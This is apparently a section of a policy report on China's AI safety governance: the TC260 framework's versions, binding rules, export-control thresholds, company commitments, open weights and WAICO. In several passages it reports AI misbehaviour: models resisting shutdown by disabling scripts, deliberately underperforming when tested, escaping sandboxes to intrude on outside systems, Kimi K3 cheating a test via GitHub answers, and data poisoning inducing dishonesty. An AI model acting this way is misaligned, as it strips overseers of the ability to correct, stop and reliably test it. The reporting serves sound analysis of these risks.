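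| Subject | Status by September 2026 | Bearing on frontier risks |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on AI-generated content | In effect since 2025 | None |
| Classifying and grading AI risks | Call for drafters in September 2025 | Indirect, if higher grades later trigger stricter rules |
| Secure use of AI applications | Draft practice guide, January 2026 | Slight, since its subject is applications |
| Identities for AI agents | Guidance, 2026 | Some, if it helps people trace what an agent did |
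| Safety of AI agents | Mandatory standard, still in drafting | Direct, if it covers agents that evade control |

Two years after version 1.0, public reports show no finished mandatory standard on frontier risks. The agent standard could become one. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) and attack real systems, so the standard's drafters may well have such models in mind. But a rule on agents' behavior would not limit how capable models become.

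### Readings of version 2.0, and doubts

In October 2025, Sheehan and Singer wrote that China's AI policy community was betting that technical standards and model tests would serve as guardrails and spare developers heavier regulation, although China's testing of frontier risks lagged behind that of the United States. They read the framework's new passages on weapons, open-weight models and loss of human control as an attempt to get ahead of large-scale risks. More important for mutual restraint, they judged that the framework was "not laying the groundwork for any specific international agreement on AI".

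Chinese experts went further. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that version 2.0 had brought existential risks into policy considerations. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, published a commentary on the CAC's website that China Daily summarised. He argued that the core objective had moved from simply preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, and called this a "major leap" in the logic of governance. He listed the long-term survival of humanity alongside national security and social stability among the things the Framework is meant to protect. The CAC controls what appears on its website, so it was evidently content for Chinese readers to see human survival as a policy concern, but the commentary does not show what the CAC would give up to address it.

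The text only partly supports Wang's reading. If human control were the core objective, one would expect the framework to specify when a developer must stop because control is in doubt. Version 1.0, published in 2024, does not, and neither Sheehan and Singer nor SESEC reports such a provision in version 2.0. Version 1.0 also sets no penalties and names no agency to check whether developers follow the guidelines.

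At least four of the 26 risks in version 1.0 of the Framework concern what people read and believe, including threats to "ideological security" and the use of AI in "cognitive warfare", while one concerns AI seizing control. This imbalance is greater in law than in the Framework, because the CAC's binding rules have dealt mainly with content.

A standards committee seems like the wrong body to order a halt, and safety rules often start as guidance, so the missing threshold is only weak evidence that Beijing would refuse one. Neither point is a reason to think that Beijing would accept one.

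### Version 3.0

TC260 launched its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026 at the opening ceremony of Cybersecurity Week, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on the state news agency's website. The next day a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, cited it when journalists asked about American warnings of AI catastrophe, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026), so the Framework now has a diplomatic use, whatever its main audience. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) was wrong to report on 21 September that Beijing was releasing the Framework "quietly".

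The Framework states in its preface that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, with each improvement helping to produce the next. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of this process will exceed human foresight and control. It also proposes work on shared norms for catastrophic AI risks, but the same paragraph makes innovation and development "the first priority" (第一要务).

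Part of what TC260 treated in 2024 as a future danger has since happened. Citing industry reports, TC260 later described models that refused to shut down and altered or disabled the shutdown script, models that deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, and models that broke out of isolation and intruded into real outside systems to improve their test scores. It named no company, but the last case resembles the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a repository for AI models. TC260 concluded that such behaviour raises new doubts about whether people can control, interrupt and reliably test AI.

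The framework treats open-weight models in a more balanced way than it did in 2025, which happens to suit Chinese companies. Users can strip the safeguards from an open model, and its maker cannot repair every copy. But the framework also criticizes closed models, the kind that leading American companies sell, as hard for outsiders to audit.

Version 3.0 adds tasks, many of them for organisations that run agents, but it is guidance, so none of them is a legal duty. According to OhmyNews, under an appendix these organisations should give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, have a person approve high-risk operations, and withdraw the agent's credentials when they retire it. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on China National Radio's website (央广网), describes a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make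 spot checks. In it, Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, conceded that China still urgently needed routine professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails.

It probably doesn't add a capability threshold at which a developer would have to pause either. It still grades risks by setting, intelligence and scale, and matches measures to the grade. The official notice, the state media reports and OhmyNews' description of the appendices mention no such threshold, which would have been the most important thing in the document and hard to leave out of an announcement.

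### The Framework against the four tests

The Framework requires little sacrifice from China, because a government that meant to win the race would also want agents that follow instructions, training data free of sabotage and software without backdoors. But such a government might have preferred to leave out the passage on recursive self-improvement, which implies that fast progress may itself be dangerous. That passage is some evidence that Chinese officials see a danger that both countries share, and so may be playing an assurance game. The two earlier versions of the Framework add little to that evidence, since the same committee wrote them.

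The AI Safety Governance Framework has become much more specific about what can go wrong than about what anyone must do. Version 3.0 describes a model disabling its own shutdown script. Version 1.0 refers to a capability threshold only once, when it discusses registering systems above "a certain threshold", and it gives no number, so a promise to register those systems would be impossible to break.

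Foreigners can read the Framework in English and track each standard as it comes out, but they would find it much harder to learn whether a Chinese laboratory had followed the guidelines while training an unreleased model. State media describe assessments involving the company, a third party and a Chinese regulator, and the published accounts mention no role for anyone from abroad.

The Framework is weakest on whether Chinese conduct would depend on American conduct. It refers to the United States only by implication, as a country that restricts exports, and the published accounts of all three versions contain no step that China would take if American developers took one too. The call for shared norms on catastrophic risk comes closest, since other countries would have to agree to them. It would become an offer only if someone more senior than a standards committee supplied the missing number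 and stated what Chinese developers would do on reaching it if American developers did the same.

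## What Chinese law and Chinese developers do about severe AI risks

Laws and business decisions are better evidence than the Framework of whether China would restrain itself. A standards committee gives up very little by describing a danger, but a developer loses money when a rule keeps its finished model off the market, and it gives rivals time to catch up when it chooses to hold a model back. By November 2026, Chinese regulators controlled chatbot content tightly, while their controls on dangerous capabilities were looser or still in draft.

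### What the leadership has ordered

In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, where leaders have historically announced major economic reforms. Its resolution contains 300 measures to complete by 2029, according to ChinaTalk's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*. One is an "AI safety supervision and regulation system" (the Chinese term again uses *anquan*), which appears in a passage on public safety that also covers biosecurity and cybersecurity. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) took its inclusion as a sign that AI safety had moved rapidly up the Party's agenda. The resolution gave no details of the system.

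On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen or so leaders, held a study session on the "development and supervision" of AI, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2025). Xi called for self-reliance and a strong focus on applications. He also called for faster lawmaking and for systems of technical monitoring, risk assessment and emergency response (China Policy, *Politburo studies AI developments*). Concordia AI, in its newsletter AI Safety in China, saw the session as a strong signal of the leadership's attention, although the session's main themes were not new.

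One contributor to DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, a forum of specialists, thought Beijing cared more about spreading AI through the economy than about backing a few chosen companies in pursuit of artificial general intelligence. If so, limiting the most capable systems might hinder Beijing's goals less than limiting how widely firms use ordinary ones.

The cabinet's next major order, the "AI Plus" opinions of August 2025 (State Council, 2025), fits this reading. It directs ministries and provinces to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, welfare and government, and stresses the value of open-source AI. The "penetration rate" of AI agents and new intelligent devices should pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to the Shanghai government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025). These are targets for use, so a pause in frontier development would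 not necessarily prevent China from meeting them.

The State Council has since told officials to slow AI adoption to protect jobs. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports that the council's opinions of 24 October 2026 call for a "steady and cautious" pace of adoption in labour-intensive industries and for job-risk assessments before officials approve projects likely to displace many workers. Beijing will evidently accept slower adoption when it fears unrest, but this doesn't show whether it would slow AI development out of fear of the technology itself.

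### What a developer must do before release

The main binding rules are the Interim Measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. They apply to companies that offer the public in China a service that can influence opinion, which in practice means nearly every chatbot. The test thresholds in the steps below come from a national standard in force since November 2025. TC260 prepared the standard with companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek, and The Wall Street Journal described it.

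1. The developer examines thousands of items of training data in each format, such as text, images and video. At least 96% must count as safe. Unsafe items include incitement to subvert state power, calls for violence or discrimination, and pictures of people used without permission.
2. It tests the model, which must refuse at least 95% of questions likely to draw out subversive or discriminatory answers.
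3. It files a safety assessment with the internet regulator's provincial office, along with its test questions, its rules for labelling data and its list of blocked keywords.
4. Officials run their own tests, and the national regulator, the CAC, adds the models that pass to a public list.

A model could pass all these steps and still be able to help someone build a weapon. The Interim Measures also exempt developers that don't offer a service to the public, so a company can train a model and use it internally without filing. A system could escape during training or internal testing, before the main Chinese safeguard applies.

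In 2023, filing delayed companies' releases by three to six months while regulators finished the rules and worked through the first approvals, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Baidu, for example, unveiled its chatbot Ernie in March and opened it to the general public at the end of August. Sheehan said approval has since become more like registration. Companies still spend many hours on the tests, the overwhelming majority of them on political and social content.

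Chinese regulation has delayed leading Chinese models, though they were behind the best American ones at the time and the delay had little to do with catastrophic risk. The officials most concerned with political control also gave up some of it to avoid a longer delay. They relaxed an early draft that required every source of training data to comply with censorship rules and reflect "core socialist values", which would have set companies back by months, according to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*.

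### Rules that come closer to severe risks

China has no comprehensive AI law, so regulators have to rely on narrower measures. A Foreign Ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that the government was speeding up research into a comprehensive law, according to a Reuters article carried by the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo.

China's legislature added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, effective from January 2026. It commits the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure, and to strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. The newsletter AI Safety in China judged that the clause adds no new legal requirements for companies. The national emergency plan now lists AI alongside earthquakes and epidemics, but the newsletter found that the related response guidelines barely mention frontier risks.

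Rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. They cover companion chatbots and ban AI partners for minors, as AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports. The rules show that Beijing is willing to close off part of a popular market, but they do not address whether a model can design a pathogen or evade its operators.

The CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry come closer in a May 2026 policy on AI agents, which lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk. They tell developers to leave final decisions with users and to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, according to another version of the Reuters article in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. How much companies must do will depend largely on the mandatory agent standard that officials are drafting.

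| Measure | Status in November 2026 | Does it reach loss of control or weapons misuse? | Known delay to a leading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing and testing of generative AI | Binding since 2023 | Hardly, since the tests mostly concern content | Three to six months in 2023 |
| AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law | In force since January 2026 | Only through a general call for monitoring | None reported |
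| Human-like AI services | Binding since July 2026 | No | None reported |
| Policy on AI agents | Issued in May 2026 | Yes, for agents that misbehave in use | None reported |
| Export controls on AI | Draft, with registration already compulsory | Yes, for hacking, sandbox escape and self-replication | Too early to tell |

### The export-control draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's export-control catalogue. The draft is the closest Chinese regulators have come to setting the capability threshold that the Framework lacks.

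The export controls have two levels. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* summarises the higher level as a ban on exporting certain systems, including AI with high success rates at executing malicious code, escaping sandboxes and replicating itself. The lower level requires a licence for the core technology of leading models. It covers any model that was trained with at least 10^26 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps, the usual measure of training effort), has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance or use.

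ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) compares these numbers with actual models. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached the computing threshold, since the largest had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four released Chinese models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, had passed two trillion parameters. The computing threshold matches the one in President Biden's 2023 order, and the commerce ministry said it had consulted international practice. Colville estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took about 10^26 operations. A worldwide cap at that level would therefore stop American developers before Chinese ones, and Beijing could support it while giving up little in the short term.

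The ministries' draft, however, restricts only sending the technology abroad. A Chinese company could still train a model well above every threshold and use it at home. For open-source exports, the ministries promise streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences. They also exempt technology that is already public, which, according to ChinaTalk, gives companies a reason to rush out new models before the rule is final.

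The proposed rules are meant partly to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure and help "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to a ministry spokesperson quoted in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). But a government determined to win an AI race would also want to keep its best technology from foreigners. ChinaTalk describes the catalogue in recent years as a list of technologies that China dominates and that give Beijing leverage over other countries. The licensing rules for leading models are thus poor evidence of restraint. The proposed ban on exporting systems that can replicate themselves or break out of a sandbox is better evidence, because it would single out abilities that safety researchers fear and forbid Chinese developers to publish a model that had them.

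### What companies have promised and what they do

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed safety commitments through the government-backed AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised to set up safety teams, have testers attack their models to find dangerous failures, and study the risks of frontier systems. Scott Singer saw "a surprising consensus" on safeguards between leading American and Chinese developers. China Media Project, in *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), welcomed the dialogue but objected that the Party's political goals limit what individual companies and scientists can do, and that parts of the state's idea of safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

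The signatories have published little about how they pursue safety. Seven experts used evidence gathered up to 3 June to grade nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). None of the three Chinese companies had published a full safety framework.

| Company | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
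|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Chinese companies score far below the American leaders, but so do xAI and France's Mistral. The grades also depend heavily on disclosure. Z.ai answered the institute's survey, but Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not, so the grades may miss some of those two companies' safety work. Chinese companies defer to government guidance on highly advanced systems, a strategy the institute called "complete passivity." That deference has an advantage for mutual restraint, because a company that waits for orders is also likely to obey an order to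 stop. Among American companies, the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally.

The most explicit Chinese stopping rule is in a framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, developed with Concordia AI. The framework sorts models into three zones. Developers may deploy a model in the green zone with routine monitoring. A model that crosses a "yellow line", an early warning, needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model crosses a "red line", its developers should suspend deployment, development or both. The framework is voluntary, but it includes a stopping rule, which the official framework lacks.

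The laboratory applied the zones to leading Chinese and foreign models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), covering seven areas that include hacking, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, but none did for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. For most models, the testers could not rule out that the model had crossed the yellow line on biological and chemical risks. They acknowledged that one-off tests miss what a person could achieve with an AI system's help over a long period. In a later round, the laboratory found that corrupting 1–5% of the training data could make a model dishonest on unrelated subjects.

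More recent results are worse. Concordia AI runs a monitoring platform that covers both American and Chinese models and combines measures of a model's dangerous abilities and safeguards into a risk index. Concordia's *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reported that the highest index had risen over a year by 31% for hacking and 38% for biological risks. AI Safety in China reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The platform had moved to a new version in July, so a change in method may explain part of that jump.

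Outside evaluators have found Chinese models closer to the frontier in ability than in safety. A joint American and British evaluation put Kimi K3 about six months behind American frontier models, according to Lawfare. SaferAI, a French organisation that rates developers' risk management, tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and found it a few months behind the best models in capability and far behind in safety, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A major Chinese state-affiliated think tank also found that most coding models lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks, AI Safety in China reported. The same think tank ranked loss of control over artificial general intelligence as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

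Kimi K3 cheated on a security test, but it didn't break out of its sandbox or attack anyone. The incident is therefore weaker evidence than it looks from the widespread news reports in August 2026, which described an escape. AI Under Heaven's *Who's Afraid of Kimi-K3?* reports that the start-up running the test had left GitHub, a code-sharing site, on the list of websites the model could visit, and the model read the answers there.

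Outsiders might not learn of an AI agent escaping its sandbox at a Chinese company. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* points out that a 2025 regulation requires Chinese companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. He searched Chinese laboratories' technical papers and found agents that exploited network access their sandboxes allowed, and some that crashed internal systems. None of the papers described an agent breaking out of a properly secured sandbox. Z.ai also took down its public list of software flaws found by GLM-5.3 and said that future findings would go through state databases.

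A few developers have made some sacrifices for safety. Moonshot removed dangerous hacking material from a model's training data, which could have made the model less useful to paying security teams. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* found that the model still scored only a few points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key hacking benchmark. A model that learns to write software very well probably also learns much of what it needs to attack software. If so, a company that wanted to limit its model's hacking ability would also have to limit its general coding skill, which would be a much larger sacrifice.

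### Open weights and later restraint

Most of China's leading developers publish their models' weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this decision can't be undone. Concordia AI wrote the framework jointly with Z.ai, one of the companies it would constrain.

Tse and colleagues explain why safeguards on an open model are fragile. A company that sells access over the internet can screen requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Once it publishes the weights, the only safeguard left is the model's own training, which can be undone by further training on a small number of harmful examples. Someone with the expertise to do this can then upload the altered model for others to use. Tse and colleagues propose judging an open model by the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of it, and treating it as dangerous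 at a lower level of capability than a closed one. They recommend that developers release a model in the yellow zone only in stages or to approved users, and that they not release one in the red zone.

Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then paying users got access over the internet, and the company published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. This is the clearest recent case of a Chinese developer holding back a leading model because of its capabilities, but the company still released it in full. Z.ai acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people modified the published model, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

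If Washington and Beijing later agreed to stop at some level of capability, they could still cap new training runs, because publishing a model doesn't supply the computing power to train a better one. But they could not withdraw open models already released. If the agreed level turned out to be too dangerous, developers of closed models could switch them off, while copies of an open model would keep running in countries outside the agreement. Developers elsewhere could also build on the published weights and narrow the gap with the two signatories, who would then face more rivals. A limit therefore has to be in place before the model it is meant to prevent is released. Tse and colleagues add that a series of releases can raise the total risk substantially even when each increase looks acceptable.

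Open weights do help with verification. Foreign evaluators can test a published model without Beijing's permission, which is how they know roughly how Kimi K3 compares with other models, and a Chinese laboratory that published everything would find it harder to hide a lead. Tse and colleagues also found no substantial evidence that open release increases the risk of loss of control, as opposed to misuse, and left that risk out of their framework for now. The evidence may change once downloaded models can act independently for weeks.

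Chinese supporters of open-weight models have serious arguments. Independent researchers can check a developer's claims by examining the model itself, and some safety research is impossible without the weights. Hospitals and ministries can run a model on their own machines without sending data abroad. Speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt it themselves. The most important argument in China's case is that openness keeps a few American firms from controlling AI. Open models also help defenders, and Z.ai's slogan, quoted by Axios, is that an open world needs "an open shield". When Hugging Face investigated the July intrusion by OpenAI's agents, the guardrails on American models blocked its requests, so it used Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

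The Chinese state also benefits from open models. Graham Webster argues in Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* that they have put Chinese technology into workflows around the world and may win China goodwill. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, they also help China work around American chip controls and spread its technical standards to poorer countries. China would give up some of these benefits by restricting the models, so a restriction would be stronger evidence that it takes AI risks seriously.

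So far Beijing has mostly encouraged open-weight models. Xi told the World AI Conference in July 2026 to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", though he warned about AI's rapid advance in the same speech, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Officials allowed the release of the weights of Kimi K3, then the world's largest open model. In early November, less than three weeks after the export-control draft, open source was the main theme of a conference co-hosted by the CAC. But Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* cautions that state support is not guaranteed, and the Jamestown Foundation sees signs of "tiered governance" that would treat models differently by risk.

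### Fast limits, and what they have been for

Optimists conclude from this record that the Chinese state could restrain its developers almost overnight, while sceptics think it restrains them mainly to protect the Party and otherwise promotes their work.

There is good evidence that China can act quickly. The 2023 rules held up a whole industry for months. AI Safety in China reported that when the AI agent OpenClaw became popular in early 2026, the national computer emergency centre warned of attacks on it in mid-March, and the Ministry of State Security published a safety manual about a week later. After Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, Chinese authorities forced the parties to reverse the deal. Companies had to register exports of the technologies covered by the October 2026 draft from the day it was published. Sheehan thinks China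 has built the machinery to deal with AI-enabled cyberattacks "about as smoothly as a country can", by adding a new kind of test to the content tests developers already run.

The evidence about the purpose of China's AI regulation favours the sceptics. Regulators test for political content more than anything else. Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025) describes a Politburo session on controlling the internet. Its translators at Georgetown University concluded that Xi seemed to see AI as more of a help than a threat to the Party's control. When Beijing has intervened forcefully, it has usually done so to protect censorship, ownership of technology or social stability.

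The two views are compatible because Beijing could have the ability to impose limits without wanting to use it. China's regulatory system mainly addresses the practical objection that Beijing could sign a mutual restraint agreement and then fail to control its own companies. The system makes an agreement more likely to hold once signed, but it doesn't make Beijing much more likely to sign.

The lack of a Chinese halt does not prove that officials are unwilling to order one. Until mid-2026 Chinese models were behind American ones, so officials had fewer occasions to stop one for being too capable. The US administration spent its first year attacking AI regulation, but changed course when such an occasion arrived. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release, as the Future of Life Institute recounts. Beijing may react in the same way to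 a Chinese model of similar power. The release of Kimi K3 counts somewhat against this, but officials may have judged that a model six months behind the frontier added little danger.

Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium thinks that only a major security incident could change Beijing's policy on open weights. In the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, she drew on China's handling of COVID-19 to suggest that the government would then close itself off rather than share what had happened. That would limit Chinese developers, perhaps severely. But American officials would not know whether Chinese laboratories had stopped building models or only stopped releasing them, so they could mistake a real slowdown for secrecy.

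## The Global AI Governance Action Plan and the World AI Cooperation Organization

American officials could more easily tell a Chinese slowdown from secrecy if both governments belonged to a body that exchanged test results and incident reports. China has sponsored the Action Plan of July 2025 and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 states agreed to found in Shanghai a year later. The United States has no part in either, and both are mainly about spreading AI to more countries, even though they sound as if they might lead to such a body.

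### Thirteen items, one of them on safety

Premier Li Qiang announced the Action Plan, but it is formally a publication of the Shanghai conference, so it has no signatories to hold to it. The English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has thirteen items. Some fit under more than one heading, but they can reasonably be grouped as follows.

| Subject | Items | What the drafters call for |
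|---|---|---|
| Development, access and infrastructure | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9, 12 | More data centres and computing power, AI in industry and public services, open-source communities, shared data, help for developing countries |
| Standards and international governance | 8, 11, 13 | Dialogue between standards bodies, the United Nations as the "main channel", exchanges between companies and between researchers |
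| Energy and environment | 7 | Efficiency standards for energy and water, low-power chips |
| Safety | 10 | Risk assessment, testing, information sharing, emergency response |

The count of eight to one slightly understates the attention to safety, because five of the other items touch on it. The Action Plan calls for technical safety guidelines for open-source communities (item 5), faster work on security standards (item 8), regular safety assessments of AI in public services (item 9) and safety cooperation between companies (item 13). Item 12 lists "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", through which one country could accept another's test results, as a form of aid to developing countries. A Chinese–American limit on frontier AI would need something similar, since each side would have to trust the other's measurements.

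Item 10 calls for timely risk assessment and "targeted prevention and response measures", intended to lead to a safety framework that many countries recognise. It proposes a system for testing and evaluating risks, and management by category and tier, meaning stricter handling for riskier systems. It also calls for sharing information on AI safety risks and threats and developing emergency responses to them. Other measures include data security, research on making AI more interpretable, ways of tracing AI services so that people cannot easily misuse them, and open platforms for sharing good practice.

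The Action Plan names almost no particular risks. It does not mention loss of control, weapons or frontier models. The 2023 Initiative had a line about keeping AI under human control and another about military AI, but the Action Plan has only the word "controllability" and nothing on military uses. Beijing's experts were well aware of these dangers, since ten months earlier TC260 had described AI seizing control from people. Chinese officials were therefore franker about catastrophe in guidance for their own companies than in a global plan. This counts against the suspicion that they bring up runaway AI mainly to please foreigners, but it also means foreign researchers found little in the Action Plan of what they were looking for.

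None of the thirteen items in the Global AI Governance Action Plan limits development. The plan calls for faster construction of digital infrastructure (item 1), "bold experimentation and exploration" and the removal of technology barriers (item 2), and more computing power and data centres around the world (item 4). The energy and water efficiency standards in item 7 come closest to a limit, but they reduce what each computation uses, so a developer could do more computing with the same power station.

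The Action Plan discusses only one of the four levels of cooperation at length, the sharing of safety knowledge. It covers incident warnings in half a sentence, which does not specify who would warn whom, how quickly, or about what.

### From a proposal to 37 signatures

Li Qiang proposed WAICO in the same speech, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Early coverage overstated its progress and power. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*, for example, described it as an already launched body that would set "inclusive standards on safety, ethics and interoperability".

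Xi Jinping first formally proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization to other leaders at a summit on 1 November 2025, when APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, met in Gyeongju, South Korea. He wanted the organisation to provide "public goods on AI" through cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, according to *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai. The United States skipped the leaders' part of the meeting (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026).

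No country had formally announced that it would join the World AI Cooperation Organization until the signing ceremony on 16 July 2026, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which draws on Reuters. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. Deputy prime ministers signed for Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres watched, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more states followed on 30 and 31 July, as the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records.

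SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists all 37 by region.

| Region | Founders, 16 July 2026 | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Laos, Cambodia, Myanmar, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Oman | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | South Africa, Kenya, Ethiopia, Algeria, Senegal, Cameroon, Zambia, Mozambique, Congo (Brazzaville), Lesotho | Togo, Tanzania, Sudan |
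| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

No G7 or European Union member is on the list, and neither are India or Singapore. Thailand's prime minister spoke at the conference the next day and congratulated the founders, but Thailand had not signed. About 80 countries and international organisations attended the conference's High-Level Meeting, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Many governments were therefore willing to attend without joining.

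Some WAICO signatories are also hedging between China and the United States. Three weeks before the ceremony, Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI equipment, which then had 24 signatories. Kazakhstan is the only Pax Silica member that also helped found WAICO, according to the lists of Pax Silica's newest partners and WAICO's founders given by Tanner and colleagues and SESEC.

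### What the agreement sets up

The agreement takes effect only once three states have ratified it. Accounts published up to late August 2026 list signatures but mention no ratifications. Most of what follows relies on an article-by-article analysis of the treaty by Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece.

Any state can apply to join the organisation. There are no membership criteria, but the Council, which is the decision-making body, must approve each application. A member can leave by giving at least a year's notice. The Council elects its own chair, and a Secretariat carries out its decisions. SESEC reports that the Council can also set up working groups and admit non-member states as observers. The United States could therefore attend without joining.

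The Council needs two-thirds of its members present to meet. It decides by consensus if it can, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. With 29 members, 20 would have to attend and 14 of those 20 could carry a decision. Magliveras puts the second number at 13, which is just short of two-thirds. With 37 members, the numbers would be 25 and 17. Magliveras worries more about the early days, when there might be only three members and two could meet and decide for everyone. He thinks one vote would then be enough, but this is true only if the other member present abstains.

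He mentions no veto and no extra votes for large countries, so in principle the other members could outvote China. This matters less because the Council has no power over anything Beijing cares about.

Members pay annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, which sorts countries into ten classes plus one for the least developed. WAICO can also earn revenue from joint projects, and its Council may accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if this doesn't distort the organisation's purposes. With the Council's approval, a Chinese AI company could therefore help fund an organisation that discusses rules for AI companies.

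The treaty restricts WAICO to civilian AI and gives it six functions:

- matching countries that need AI products and services with those that can supply them;
- helping members build up their own skills and institutions, or "capacity building";
- aligning members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and sharing good practice;
- promoting joint science and an open-source ecosystem;
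- promoting global governance of AI in step with the UN's work;
- cooperating with other international organisations.

One of the treaty's four purposes is to address AI risks together, but none of the six functions is specifically about safety. The organisation is also restricted to civilian AI, which excludes the most obvious bans on particular uses, such as a ban on using AI in nuclear launch decisions.

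WAICO can help its members agree on common standards. Magliveras suggests it could also adopt binding principles and guidelines without a further treaty, but he does not point to an article that would oblige members to obey them. He describes no power to inspect AI developers or penalise states. A lawyer summarising the treaty would very likely have mentioned an inspection power like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks nuclear sites, because it would be so striking in an AI treaty.

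### Xi's speech and the papers of the 2026 conference

Xi opened the World AI Conference in person for the first time on 17 July, the day after the signing. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), he began with questions that safety researchers would recognise, including "How to get along with thinking machines?" He then made four points, of which the first was about openness and innovation, the third about mutual learning between civilisations and the fourth about global governance.

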